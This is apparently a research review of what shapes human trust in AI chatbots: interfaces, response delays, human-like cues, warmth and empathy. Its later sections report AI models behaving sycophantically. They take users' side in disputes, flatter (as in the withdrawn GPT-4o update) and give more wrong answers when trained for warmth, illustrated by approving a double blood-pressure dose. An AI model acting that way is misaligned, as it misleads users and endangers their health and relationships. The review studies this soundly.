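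Users of the GPT-4 chatbot held firm significantly less often than people with the dashboard, even though they spent the longest on the task. They also understood the AI less well by one objective measure, how closely the factors they named as most important matched the AI's own. He and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's fluent, plausible replies gave people the illusion that they understood the AI. The evidence that fluency was the cause is limited, since the GPT-4 chatbot wasn't part of the preregistered plan and its users didn't hold firm significantly less often than users of the button chatbots.

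Two experiments on factory data found that people can prefer a chatbot without being more confident in it. In *Comparing LLM-Based Conversational and Graphical Interfaces for Industrial Decision Tasks*, Figliè, Caputo and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people, most of whom had studied computer science, to use both a dashboard and a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Their tasks included finding the machine that wasted the most energy while idle. Twelve people rated the chatbot as more useful and two chose the dashboard. When rating confidence, eight chose the chatbot, eight chose the dashboard and four chose both.

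Participants also said which interface they would choose in different circumstances:

| What matters most | Chatbot | Dashboard | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 15 | 3 | 2 |
| A direct answer | 14 | 2 | 4 |
| Confidence | 0 | 18 | 2 |

In interviews, people said the chatbot saved them from searching through charts and remembering numbers, while the dashboard gave them confidence because they could see the underlying data. Some tested the chatbot by repeating a question to see whether the answer changed, which used up part of the time it had saved. People's stated preferences may not predict which answers they believe. In Anderl and colleagues' experiments, people said they trusted encyclopedias more but still believed chatbots' answers. Similarly, the 18 who would choose a dashboard for confidence might still accept a chatbot's wrong answer when they were in a hurry.

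*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (Figliè, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment that tested actual performance. The researchers gave 134 industrial managers either a chatbot based on GPT-4o or a dashboard, and set them three tasks of increasing difficulty. They scored each answer by how close it came to the best one; the scores are shown here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Accuracy with chatbot | Accuracy with dashboard | Time with chatbot | Time with dashboard |
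|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 93 | 86 | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Medium | 87 | 83 | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Hard | 47 | 50 | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

Managers who used the chatbot reported less mental effort overall and finished the easy task about a third faster. They were no faster on the harder tasks, which required comparing more figures. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the interfaces, and the paper's analyses give conflicting results on whether the seven-point gap on the easy task was reliable. The tasks always came in the same order, so the chatbot's speed advantage may have disappeared partly because people had learned the dashboard during the first task. A newer model might do better on the hard task, but users would still have to compare figures from several messages instead of seeing them side by side.

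The managers were about equally willing to act on either interface's information alone, but those with the chatbot were more willing than those with the dashboard to act on it after checking it with another analytical tool. This was a side result from one of three questions about reliance, but checking is sensible when a system is quick and sometimes wrong. Neither experiment measured how often people accepted wrong answers from the chatbot, so it is unclear whether users were as careful as they said.

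### A pause before the answer

In a conversation, people may also take a pause before a reply as a sign of thought or, as with the restaurant's hygiene grade, of reluctance. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested how long a chatbot should take to start answering. They gave 240 American adults a chatbot based on GPT-4o that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before the first word of each answer. Each person completed three tasks of one kind, either creative work, such as writing a slogan, or giving advice, such as to a colleague who couldn't concentrate at home.

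Participants who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful (5.76 out of 7) than those who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). The 2-second group also rated the answers as less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44). The same model wrote the answers in every group, so the waiting time was not a sign of their quality.

Average agreement with "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant" was between 5.80 and 6.19 in all conditions, with no significant differences. With about 80 people for each delay, the study could have missed a small effect. The result for usefulness is also weak, because the researchers tested seven ratings and this result would no longer be significant after correcting for that number. The result for thoughtfulness would only just remain significant.

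Participants' comments help explain why a slow answer can seem better. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, 45% said it made little or no difference, and 14% suspected a technical fault, most often after the longest waits. Tan and colleagues also cite an experiment in which messages such as "Analyzing your request..." raised trust when shown during a pause, so what the screen shows may matter as well as how long people wait.

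In real products, a long wait can be a sign of a more accurate answer, since many companies offer both a quick mode and a slower one that reasons for longer. Adding a delay to the quick mode would make its answers seem more thoughtful without improving them. It is unclear whether people would then accept more wrong answers, because Tan and colleagues didn't plant any errors in the answers.

They also kept the text speed constant once an answer had begun, so their results don't show how typed-out text affects trust. In the earlier experiment on text speed, people rated text highest at a medium pace, but watching an answer appear may affect people differently from waiting for it to start.

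Waiting did little to make people more careful, although some forcing designs rely on it to do so. Only five of the 140 people who noticed a delay said they had used it productively, for instance to plan their next question or reread the instructions. All five had waited 9 seconds.

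## Do faces, names and human-like language increase trust?

Human-like features slightly improve people's overall response to a chatbot, but several recent experiments found little or no increase in trust. Where trust did rise, people became more confident that the system meant well, which is different from thinking it was competent. Users differ in how human they find a chatbot, and researchers disagree about which users the design influences most.

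### Two opposite predictions

Designers can add most anthropomorphic cues without changing what a system can do. Researchers have tested cues like these:

| Cue | Machine-like version | Human-like version |
|---|---|---|
| Picture | A computer | A photograph of a person |
| Name | "bot#156" | "David" |
| Pronoun | "Here's what the system found" | "Here's what I found" |
| Manner | Distant and procedural | Friendly, with small talk |
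| Claimed identity | A reminder that it is an AI | A claim to have feelings or a body |

If people apply social rules to computers, each human-like version should increase trust. But human-like machines might instead make people uneasy or disappoint them. *Humanizing Machines* (2025), a framework for designing language models, reports that "I" and emotional language raise credibility but backfire when the system falls short, because users expected more of it. For example, a bank customer might expect "David" to remember yesterday's conversation, and be more annoyed if it forgot than if "bot#156" did.

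Both predictions could be right at different times. Users might trust a human-like chatbot more at first, then lose that trust after it makes a mistake. An experiment in which the chatbot never makes a mistake can test only the initial effect.

### The average across 142 papers

*The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) is a meta-analysis of experiments that made text chatbots more or less human-like. It covers 800 effect sizes from 142 papers, with 41,642 participants. Klein looked for unpublished research as well as published papers, which makes it less likely that the average reflects only experiments that found an effect.

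On average, the human-like versions did better by g = 0.36, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.44. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation of scores within the groups. To see what 0.36 means, pick one user of the human-like version and one user of the plain version at random. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the chance that the first user's score is higher is:

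P = Φ(g ÷ √2) = Φ(0.36 ÷ 1.41) ≈ 0.60

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. The user of the human-like version would therefore have the higher score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the cues had no effect. The confidence interval corresponds to 58% to 62%.

Klein's average of 0.36 combines trust with attitudes, perceptions, emotions, rapport and behaviour, so it is not an estimate for trust alone. The benefit also varied between outcomes and conditions. A friendly name could contribute to the average by making a chatbot more pleasant, even if nobody trusted it more.

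*The Impact of Anthropomorphism in Artificial Intelligence Agents on Human-Agent Trust* (Zhou, Zhao and Zhao) pooled 62 studies on trust, with 18,878 participants. Trust had a moderate positive correlation with human-like features, including appearance, movement, personality and voice. The correlation was larger for agents without a physical body than for robots, and larger when people interacted with the agent remotely.

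### A human impression and a human design

A correlation between human-likeness and trust can mean that people trust a chatbot more when a designer gives it a face, or that the people who see it as human are the ones who trust it. Reani, He and Bao (2026) measured both in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*. Their 1,256 participants, most of them American, asked an AI adviser how to invest their savings. The adviser's eight versions combined a computer image or a photograph of a man, the name "bot#156" or "David", and machine-like or human-like language. The table shows how human the adviser seemed, on a scale from 1 to 7.

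| Cue | Machine-like version | Human-like version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manner | 3.71 | 4.00 | 0.29 |
| Picture | 3.75 | 3.95 | 0.20 (borderline) |
| Name | 3.85 | 3.86 | 0.01 (not significant) |

Writing style mattered most, and the name alone made no difference. No cue or combination of cues significantly changed participants' trust in the adviser's competence or goodwill. But participants who saw the adviser as more human trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for trust in its competence and 0.59 for trust in its goodwill.

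These results are compatible because the design had little effect on how human the adviser seemed. Differences between the eight versions accounted for only 1.6% of the variation in perceived human-likeness. The human-like manner raised perceived human-likeness by about 0.18 standard deviations. Even if the whole correlation of 0.59 were causal, this would raise trust in the adviser's goodwill by only about 0.1 standard deviations (0.18 × 0.59). With some 630 people on each side of the comparison, the experiment would miss an effect that small more than half the time.

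The correlation between how human an adviser seems and how much people trust it may not be causal. Someone who is enthusiastic about AI may rate any adviser as both more human and more trustworthy, whatever its picture. Researchers will therefore tend to find a strong link when they correlate people's impressions with their trust, but may find no effect when they change the adviser's picture or name.

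A chatbot's use of "I" may also have little effect on trust. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026), in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, analysed ratings from 1,485 American adults, taken from a larger experiment that Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues (2024) reported in *Believing Anthropomorphism*. Each participant had read 20 answers on health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, which began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The pronoun made no difference to how human or trustworthy the system seemed, or to how accurate people thought its answers were, whereas adding a voice slightly raised ratings of human-likeness and accuracy. Participants may have stopped reading an opening that they saw 20 times, so a chatbot that talks about itself in more varied ways could have a stronger effect. All 20 answers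 were accurate, so we can't tell from the ratings whether a voice would also have made wrong answers more believable.

### Entrusting points to "Alex"

Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, tested whether human-like cues change behaviour. They had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o in their own language about everyday subjects such as food. They varied two sets of cues. The first was a human emoji, a name such as Alex, an informal tone and an uneven response speed, and the second was warmth, empathy and social questions. All participants knew they were talking to an AI.

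After the chat, participants played a trust game for real rewards, deciding how many of 100 points to entrust to the AI. They rated the version with both sets of cues 0.39 points more human on a 5-point scale than the version with neither, and engaged with it more, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. But they entrusted almost the same number of points to both versions (d = 0.002), and the experiment was large enough to rule out a difference of 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly either.

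The cues did not make the chatbot seem more intelligent or competent, or make people feel that it shared their goals. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that trust may depend on those judgements, which would explain why the cues did not increase it. A company could therefore use such cues to make people talk to its chatbot for longer without making them trust it more.

The trust game is better evidence than a rating, but it only measures how people expect a partner to treat them, not whether they believe its answers. Someone could refuse to give "Alex" any points and still believe what it said about a drug dose. The conversations were also casual and lasted about five minutes at most, so they don't show what happens when people want medical or financial help, or after months of use.

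### Meaning well and being right

The three parts of trustworthiness that Mayer and colleagues described (ability, benevolence and integrity) help explain some of the weaker results. Krämer, Lamia and colleagues (2025), in *Tricking into Trusting?*, tested two cues in ChatGPT on 617 people: a typing display and addressing the user personally. The typing display significantly raised trust in ChatGPT's benevolence, but not in its ability or integrity. People inclined to see human qualities in objects did not respond more strongly than others. Two cues and three kinds of trust make six comparisons, so a single positive result is modest evidence.

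Krämer and colleagues also found that people who felt ChatGPT was similar to them trusted it more, but this feeling did not explain the effect of typing. As in the experiment on financial advice, trust was associated with an impression that the design did not produce. A separate paper, *My AI is not My (Virtual) Friend* (Krämer, Kühn and Horstmann, 2025), describes a chatbot whose human-like cues did not foster trust.

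Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a similar split with a different kind of cue in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* They showed 270 American Reddit users an AI assistant beside a Reddit post. The assistant performed either one function (a summary) or three (a summary, topic tags and a fact-check), with or without a short explanation of its output. Showing three functions made people think the assistant could do more things, but did not reliably make it seem more intelligent, human or trustworthy. The explanation had no reliable effect on any of the six outcomes measured.

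People's impressions were again more closely related to one another than to the design. Participants who thought the assistant was intelligent rated its ability, integrity and benevolence higher. Among those who thought it equally intelligent, participants who saw it as more human rated its benevolence higher, but not reliably its ability or integrity. This is a correlation, because Mao and colleagues didn't vary human-likeness. Together with the result for typing, though, it suggests that a human manner mainly influences whether people think a system acts in their interest.

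Human-like cues could therefore be less dangerous for factual questions than critics fear, because users can think an assistant is kind without thinking it knows the right dose. The risk is greater when the interests of the company running the assistant may conflict with the user's. A shopper who believes that a shopping assistant called "David" is looking after her may not ask whether the store earns more from the product it recommends. Averaging all three kinds of trust would hide this difference, because a rise in perceived benevolence alone would look like a small rise in overall trust.

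### Faces that are almost human

In 1970 the roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as robots become more human-like, until the robots look almost human and start to seem eerie. He thought liking would recover only when a robot became nearly impossible to tell from a real person, and he called the dip in liking the uncanny valley. If people also distrust what they find eerie, a nearly lifelike avatar could earn less trust than a cartoon.

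Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, reviewed 53 studies of the uncanny valley and trust. Many reported that eeriness undermined trust, but others found no significant effect. Most used still images or imaginary situations, and most measured trust by asking people about it. Some researchers could not produce the uncanny valley they wanted to test, so their results don't show whether it affects trust.

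Alipour and colleagues cite two sets of criteria for a proper test of the uncanny valley, one requiring at least three levels of human-likeness and the other at least five. Participants must rate how human each example looks, and researchers must measure eeriness directly and find a dip among the nearly human examples. A corpse or a zombie may be eerie, but it isn't evidence of the valley, because people have other reasons to find it disturbing.

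Ordinary chatbot experiments don't meet these criteria. Reani and colleagues compared a computer image with a photograph of a real person, leaving out the range between them where the uncanny valley should be. They cite an earlier experiment in which Aubel and colleagues varied a banking agent's appearance more gradually. People's sense of risk did not rise or fall steadily as the agent looked more human, which fits the uncanny valley. The danger probably applies more to animated faces than to names or pronouns, since text has no face that could look slightly wrong.

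People may say they trust a human-looking face more without acting on that trust. Alipour and colleagues describe an experiment by Kulms and Kopp in which participants reported more trust in an adviser that looked more human. However, how far they actually trusted its advice during the task depended mainly on how good the advice was, and the adviser's appearance had no effect.

### Why averages and single experiments disagree

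Part of the disagreement comes from people rating agents they have never used. The University of Basel's *Conversing with chatbots* describes a typical procedure. Participants saw examples of other people's conversations with "Conversea", a chatbot the researchers had invented, and then imagined talking to it themselves. A face or a name may influence such a first impression because participants have little else to judge by, whereas someone who has used a chatbot for ten minutes also knows whether it answered her question.

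In *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses*, Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of earlier meta-analyses that had found human-likeness to increase trust. Their own review excluded studies in which people only rated an agent or its output, but kept those in which people imagined an interaction. It compared responses to artificial agents with responses to human partners who did the job equally well. A negative g means the agent scored lower.

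| Response | g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trust shown in behaviour | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Trust that people reported | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Likeability | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Competence | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |

People liked the agents less than the human partners and thought them less competent, but trusted them about as much. This suggests that seeming human is not enough to win trust, since even real humans had no clear advantage. There is strong evidence against a difference in trusting behaviour, but people may report slightly more trust in humans, and results for reported trust varied widely between studies.

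This comparison doesn't show whether designers should add a face. Human partners may have been trusted more because they seemed kinder but less because people expect machines to be more accurate, and these effects may have cancelled out. Many of the agents were also robots or virtual humans that already looked human. Appearance did affect other responses, since people saw agents as significantly less likeable and less competent than human partners, but not when the two looked the same. None of the studies used generative AI, because Zhou and colleagues found none that met their criteria.

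Averages and recent experiments may also disagree because chatbots have changed. A simple chatbot from 2018 gave stiff, scripted replies, and a name and some small talk could make it seem much more human. A language model already writes like a person. In an earlier test with 1,100 people in ten countries, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told GPT-4o not to attribute human characteristics to itself, and almost 68% of participants still rated it as somewhat or completely human-like. Asked what made it seem human or not, participants most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32%), whether it understood their point of view (24%) and its speed (23%). Adding the name "Alex" may change little because the model already seems human in most ways without it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it by comparing old and new chatbots with the same cues.

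People who only read a conversation can also judge human-like language more harshly than the averages suggest. For *CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026), a language model wrote 2,240 conversations between a user and a chatbot. In most of them, the chatbot behaved like a companion, for example by validating the user's feelings, using endearments such as "dear" or claiming to have emotions or a body. In two experiments, with 628 and 3,646 participants, these behaviours made readers like the chatbot less and trust its competence less. In the larger experiment, they also made it seem less human. Actual users might have reacted differently, because an endearment that sounds false to an onlooker can please the person who receives it.

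### Which users respond more

Older and younger people differ in how human they find AI. In the study by Cohn and colleagues, members of Generation Z, aged 18 to 26, rated the system about one point below average for human-likeness, on a scale with a maximum of 25. They also rated it as less trustworthy and its answers as less accurate. Baby boomers, aged 58 to 77, rated it as more human than average but its answers as less accurate, so finding a system human doesn't always mean believing it. In the ten-country test, perceived human-likeness rose with age until about 48, based on the published coefficients, and then fell.

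These differences concern how people see AI in general, not how much a cue influences them. Cohn and colleagues found that the cues had much the same effect on ratings in every generation, so a young user may start out more sceptical without being any harder to influence. Anthis and colleagues, however, found that companion-like behaviour lowered trust more among women and older people.

The effect of human-likeness may also depend on how much people know about the subject. In the experiment on financial advice, people who saw the adviser as more human tended to trust its competence more, and therefore to see its recommendation as less risky. This link was about a third weaker among people who said they knew a lot about investing. Among those people, seeing the adviser as human went with a greater sense of risk overall. If these links are causal, seeing the adviser as human reassures the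 customers least able to judge the advice, but the participants rated their own knowledge and the effects were small.

The evidence on culture is contradictory. *Bridging the trust gap* (Gupta and Chauhan, 2026) combined correlations from 40 publications and found that human-likeness was more closely linked to trust in Eastern cultures than in Western ones. The link was weaker in more individualistic countries. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that average ratings of human-likeness were higher across Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria (3.98 out of 5) than across Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States (3.29), a division that doesn't follow East and West.

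The effects also differed between countries. Human-like cues raised self-reported trust in Brazil. In Japan, the version with a name, an emoji and an informal tone, but without the added warmth, lowered it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues suggest that Japanese users may be more familiar with human-like machines and quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic. However, each version had only about 100 users per country, and about five of the 108 comparisons (six countries, three human-like versions and six outcomes) would be significant at the usual threshold by chance alone.

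Some differences that look like attitudes to AI may come from translation. According to *Humanizing Machines*, Americans take the hedge "maybe" as polite, while Koreans take it as evasive. A chatbot that uses the same friendly script in both countries may therefore seem considerate to Americans and shifty to Koreans, even if both groups have the same opinion of machines.

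## Does trust built on warmth and agreement survive errors?

Trust built on warmth and agreement partly survives errors, according to the limited evidence. When a chatbot that acted like a friend gave losing investment advice, people's trust ratings fell less than they did for one that acted like a servant. But people cut the money they entrusted to the two chatbots by amounts that did not differ significantly. Before an error, warmth and agreement raise trust, though visible competence raises it much more. Warmth may also make errors more common, because models trained to sound warm give more wrong answers.

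### Warmth, empathy, competence and sycophancy

Suppose a man has missed a blood-pressure tablet and tells a chatbot that he plans to take two tomorrow. These invented replies show five qualities that are easy to confuse:

| Quality | Example |
|---|---|
| Warmth (a friendly tone) | "Hello! I'm so glad you asked." |
| Cognitive empathy (showing an understanding of what the user thinks or feels) | "You're worried that one missed tablet has undone your progress." |
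| Affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling) | "That makes me anxious too." |
| Competence (giving capable, coherent help) | "Don't take two. Take the next one at the usual time." |
| Sycophancy (agreeing at the expense of accuracy) | "Yes, taking two will make up for it." |

A chatbot could combine warmth, empathy and competence in one reply. It could also be sycophantic without warmth, by approving a user's plan in a clinical tone.

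In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out that a sycophantic reply may be true. If the man had planned to skip the missed tablet, a chatbot that approves every plan would have approved that one too. One reply is often not enough to reveal sycophancy, so a researcher may have to check what the model tells users who hold the opposite view. Du and colleagues also note that human flatterers usually want something, whereas a model agrees because its training favoured agreement over accuracy.

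### Competence counts for more than tone

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, varied most of these qualities separately. Their 115 participants, mostly students, had more than 2,000 exchanges with a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. For about half the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, in all nine combinations. For the others, they varied the two kinds of empathy in the same way. The table shows how much ratings on a 7-point scale rose when a quality went from minimal to maximal.

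| Quality | Rise in trust | Rise in human-likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 2.31 | Not significant |
| Warmth | 0.60 | 1.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| Affective empathy | Not significant | 0.49 |

Competence raised trust nearly four times as much as warmth did. The ratio depends on how extreme the instructions were, since a chatbot told to be incompetent may differ more from a capable one than a cool chatbot does from a friendly one. Medium warmth produced almost all of the gain in trust (0.54 points), so making a friendly chatbot gushing would add little.

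Affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human but did not make users trust it more. Names and informal language had a similar effect in some of the experiments on human-like design. Showing that it understood the user did raise trust, perhaps because a chatbot that has misunderstood a question is unlikely to answer it well.

Warmth seemed to add about as much trust to an incompetent chatbot as to a competent one, with no sign of an interaction between warmth and competence (p = 0.90). A friendly tone would therefore raise trust without helping users tell good chatbots from bad ones. The large effect of competence is more reassuring, but it shows only that people notice when help is visibly poor.

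Patients may respond more strongly to empathy. In *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses*, Ouyang, Du and colleagues (2026) showed people six versions of a medical chatbot's screen, pairing a real woman's face, a cartoon face or an abstract icon with either empathic or non-empathic replies. People trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it when its face was more human or its replies were empathic, and each cue strengthened the other's effect.

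The medical study's result seems to conflict with the experiment on financial advice, in which a photograph made no significant difference to trust. But each participant in the medical study saw all six versions, which makes differences easy to notice, and viewed them as still screens from imaginary consultations. The empathic replies also combined understanding with sympathy and practical support, so the result doesn't contradict Kadambi and colleagues' finding about affective empathy alone.

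A human face and empathic replies together produced an extra increase in trust ratings, but eye-tracking showed no matching change in where people looked. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that cues can reinforce each other in people's judgements without doing so in their attention. Their data can't show whether people read the medical advice more or less critically, because someone may look at a sentence for a long time and still believe it.

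### Following an AI that seems to understand

A rise in trust matters more if people then act on the advice. Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, tested whether people follow an AI more when it seems to understand them. Understanding a person is not evidence of knowing the facts. They asked 462 working adults six questions about which of two countries had the larger population. After each answer, the AI recommended the other country.

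For half of the participants, the AI recorded the answer and made its recommendation. For the others, it first acknowledged their point of view, called their answer understandable and worded its recommendation with that answer in mind. It still disagreed with them, so it showed warmth and apparent understanding without sycophancy.

| AI's manner | Switched when wrong and the AI was right | Switched when right and the AI was wrong |
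|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 26.3% | 24.2% |
| Socially perceptive | 39.4% | 32.3% |

The socially perceptive manner made people more likely to accept both right and wrong advice. The gap between the two acceptance rates grew from about 2 to 7 percentage points, but the difference was not significant, and the experiment was not a proper test of whether people could tell right advice from wrong. Because the AI always disagreed, its advice was right only when the participant had been wrong. People who were unsure of an answer may have been wrong more often and also more willing to change it.

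Participants' initial answers were right 64% of the time. If that share was the same in both groups, the switching rates imply that about 58% of final answers were right with either manner. The AI made people less accurate overall because it was right in only 36% of cases. At these switching rates, the perceptive manner would start to improve decisions if the AI were right in more than about 38% of disagreements, and a good AI might easily exceed that. The extra reliance was still unjustified, because nothing in the friendlier message showed that the advice was more accurate.

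The perceptive message was also longer and more personal, so the experiment can't show which feature made the difference. People who considered themselves better at evaluating AI reported checking its output more often, but they were not significantly less influenced by the perceptive manner.

### People trust an AI that takes their side

Sycophancy changes the advice itself, unlike the manner that Mizrak and colleagues tested. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by measuring how common it was in 11 AI models. When members of a Reddit forum had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models said the writer was not at fault in 51% of cases on average. The forum's verdict is a matter of opinion, so the models were not necessarily wrong, but any errors consistently favoured the user.

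The researchers then ran two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants imagined themselves in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with an AI that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not. The table shows the effect of sycophancy on 7-point scales.

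| Rating | Imagined dispute | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

Participants also trusted the sycophantic AI more, rated its replies about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to use it again. In the imagined disputes, they therefore gave higher ratings to replies that most forum members would have rejected. In the real conflicts, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the support may have been deserved.

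Cheng and colleagues found that these effects did not depend on whether the AI's style was human-like or machine-like, so removing the friendly language but keeping the agreement would probably not solve the problem. The sycophantic AI also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often. This may be one reason users became less willing to make amends, although the researchers did not test it separately.

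### When agreement looks insincere

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, separated agreement from praise. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot that either moved towards the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides. It also either complimented the user or stayed neutral. Participants rated how authentic the chatbot seemed, on a 7-point scale:

| Chatbot's manner | Moved towards the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
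|---|---|---|
| Complimentary | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral | 4.09 | 3.71 |

Agreeing with users made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic but the complimentary one less authentic. Sun and Wang suggest that people take a single friendly signal at face value but become suspicious when several appear together. Users can take agreement alone as a sign that their argument was convincing, but when the chatbot also keeps praising them, the agreement starts to look like a tactic. One participant compared such a chatbot to a "yes man". Another, whose neutral chatbot had agreed with him, thought it agreed because he was making good points.

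These scores measure authenticity, so the evidence about trust is less direct. Sun and Wang used a statistical model in which authenticity influences trust. It indicated that when the chatbot was complimentary, agreement lowered trust through its effect on authenticity. But agreement also made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws, which was associated with higher trust in the chatbot's ability. Compliments increased social presence, which was also associated with higher trust. The combined effect of praise and agreement on trust could therefore be positive or negative.

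The result for authenticity is also fragile. The overall pattern was significant (p = 0.033), but the published standard errors suggest that neither of the two differences would be significant alone. The result needs to be replicated, preferably with a subject people care about more.

The two papers on sycophancy may differ in their findings partly because of the subjects discussed. People talking about their own conflicts have more reason to welcome support than people discussing driverless cars. Sun and Wang's chatbot also gave a balanced view before switching to agree with the user, which made its sycophancy easier to notice than if it had taken the user's side from the start.

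OpenAI faced this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. Sun and Wang quote OpenAI as saying the update had made the model "overly flattering or agreeable". OpenAI acknowledged that optimising for users' short-term satisfaction had led to "overly supportive but disingenuous" responses. Cheng and colleagues' results help explain how this can happen. If users rate replies higher when the replies take their side, and a company trains its model on those ratings, the model will learn to take their side more often.

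The flattery in that update was easy to notice. If Sun and Wang are right, users would complain less about a model that agrees with them in a neutral tone, which would make the problem harder for a company to detect through user feedback.

### Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth affects accuracy in five models, including GPT-4o. They rewrote replies from real conversations in a warmer style, trying to keep the content the same, and trained the models on the result. They then compared the warm models with the originals on questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

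The warm models gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average and 8.6 points on the medical questions. The paper's summary gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average. The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what the researchers added to the question:

| Added to the question | Extra wrong answers from warm models |
|---|---|
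| Nothing | 7.4 points |
| The user is sad | 11.9 points |
| The user states a wrong belief | 11.0 points |
| The user states a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

These estimates come from separate analyses, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the models did worst in situations where a kind person might hesitate to contradict someone. A warm model is most likely to be wrong with a user like the man with the missed tablet, if he is upset and already believes he should take two.

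Training a model on any new set of replies can damage it, so the researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower to 3 points higher than the originals'. Apart from the smallest model, which did worse on the knowledge test, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a company that relied on such tests could miss the problem.

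One objection is that the models may have learned to be less accurate from the validating language in the warm replies, rather than from the empathy and informal wording. The researchers did not separate these effects, and a company could try to train for friendliness without validation. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest using examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. They also acknowledge that commercial developers may use more sophisticated training than theirs. Instructing the models to be warm, without retraining them, had smaller and less consistent effects.

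Warmth could therefore raise trust while lowering trustworthiness. Participants in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment trusted a warm chatbot more, but if its warmth came from training like this, they would have had reason to trust it slightly less. Nobody has shown both effects in the same chatbot, and a developer who checks accuracy after such training may be able to avoid making the chatbot less trustworthy.

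### A friend and a servant lose money

In *Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots*, Mou, Ye and Ma (2026) tested whether trust survives errors by having 132 students in China play an investment game with a chatbot called Tobi. A hidden researcher wrote Tobi's messages from a script. In each of seven rounds, participants received 100 virtual coins, read Tobi's analysis of a digital artwork and decided how many coins to entrust to it. They then learned the outcome and rated their trust in Tobi from 0 to 10. The researchers made Tobi fail in the fourth and sixth rounds, so participants lost money in those rounds and made a profit in the others.

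For about half of the participants, Tobi was presented as a friend who said "I", called them "friend" and spoke casually. For the rest, Tobi was presented as a servant who called them "master" and used formal language. Both versions gave the same kind of news about gains and losses.

| Measure | Friend | Servant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins entrusted in round 1 | 76.0 | 65.7 | Significant |
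| Coins entrusted in round 2 | 82.4 | 69.2 | Significant |
| Fall in trust rating after the first loss | 1.53 | 2.58 | Significant |
| Fall in coins entrusted after the first loss | – | – | Not significant |
| Recovery of ratings and coins | – | – | Not significant |
| Overall trust in Tobi at the end (1 to 5) | 3.67 | 3.74 | Not significant |

People entrusted more money to the friend than to the servant before seeing how good its advice was. After the first loss, their trust ratings fell about a point less for the friend than for the servant. Mou and colleagues had expected the reverse, because a friend's failure can feel like a betrayal. They suggest that people forgive a friend more easily and expect a servant to be efficient.

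The statistical tests don't support the further claim in the paper's summary that the friend was better at repairing trust. Neither ratings nor investments recovered significantly more with the friend, and by the end people trusted the two about equally. Tobi's friendly manner seems to have raised trust at the start and made one drop in trust smaller, with no clear lasting benefit.

Earlier studies of human-like design also disagree. Mizrak and colleagues cite one experiment in which human-like agents kept people's trust better after failures, and another in which a human-like chatbot drew stronger negative reactions when it failed a customer. The user's reason for talking to the chatbot may matter, since a customer with an unsolved problem has less reason to forgive a failure than a student playing with virtual coins.

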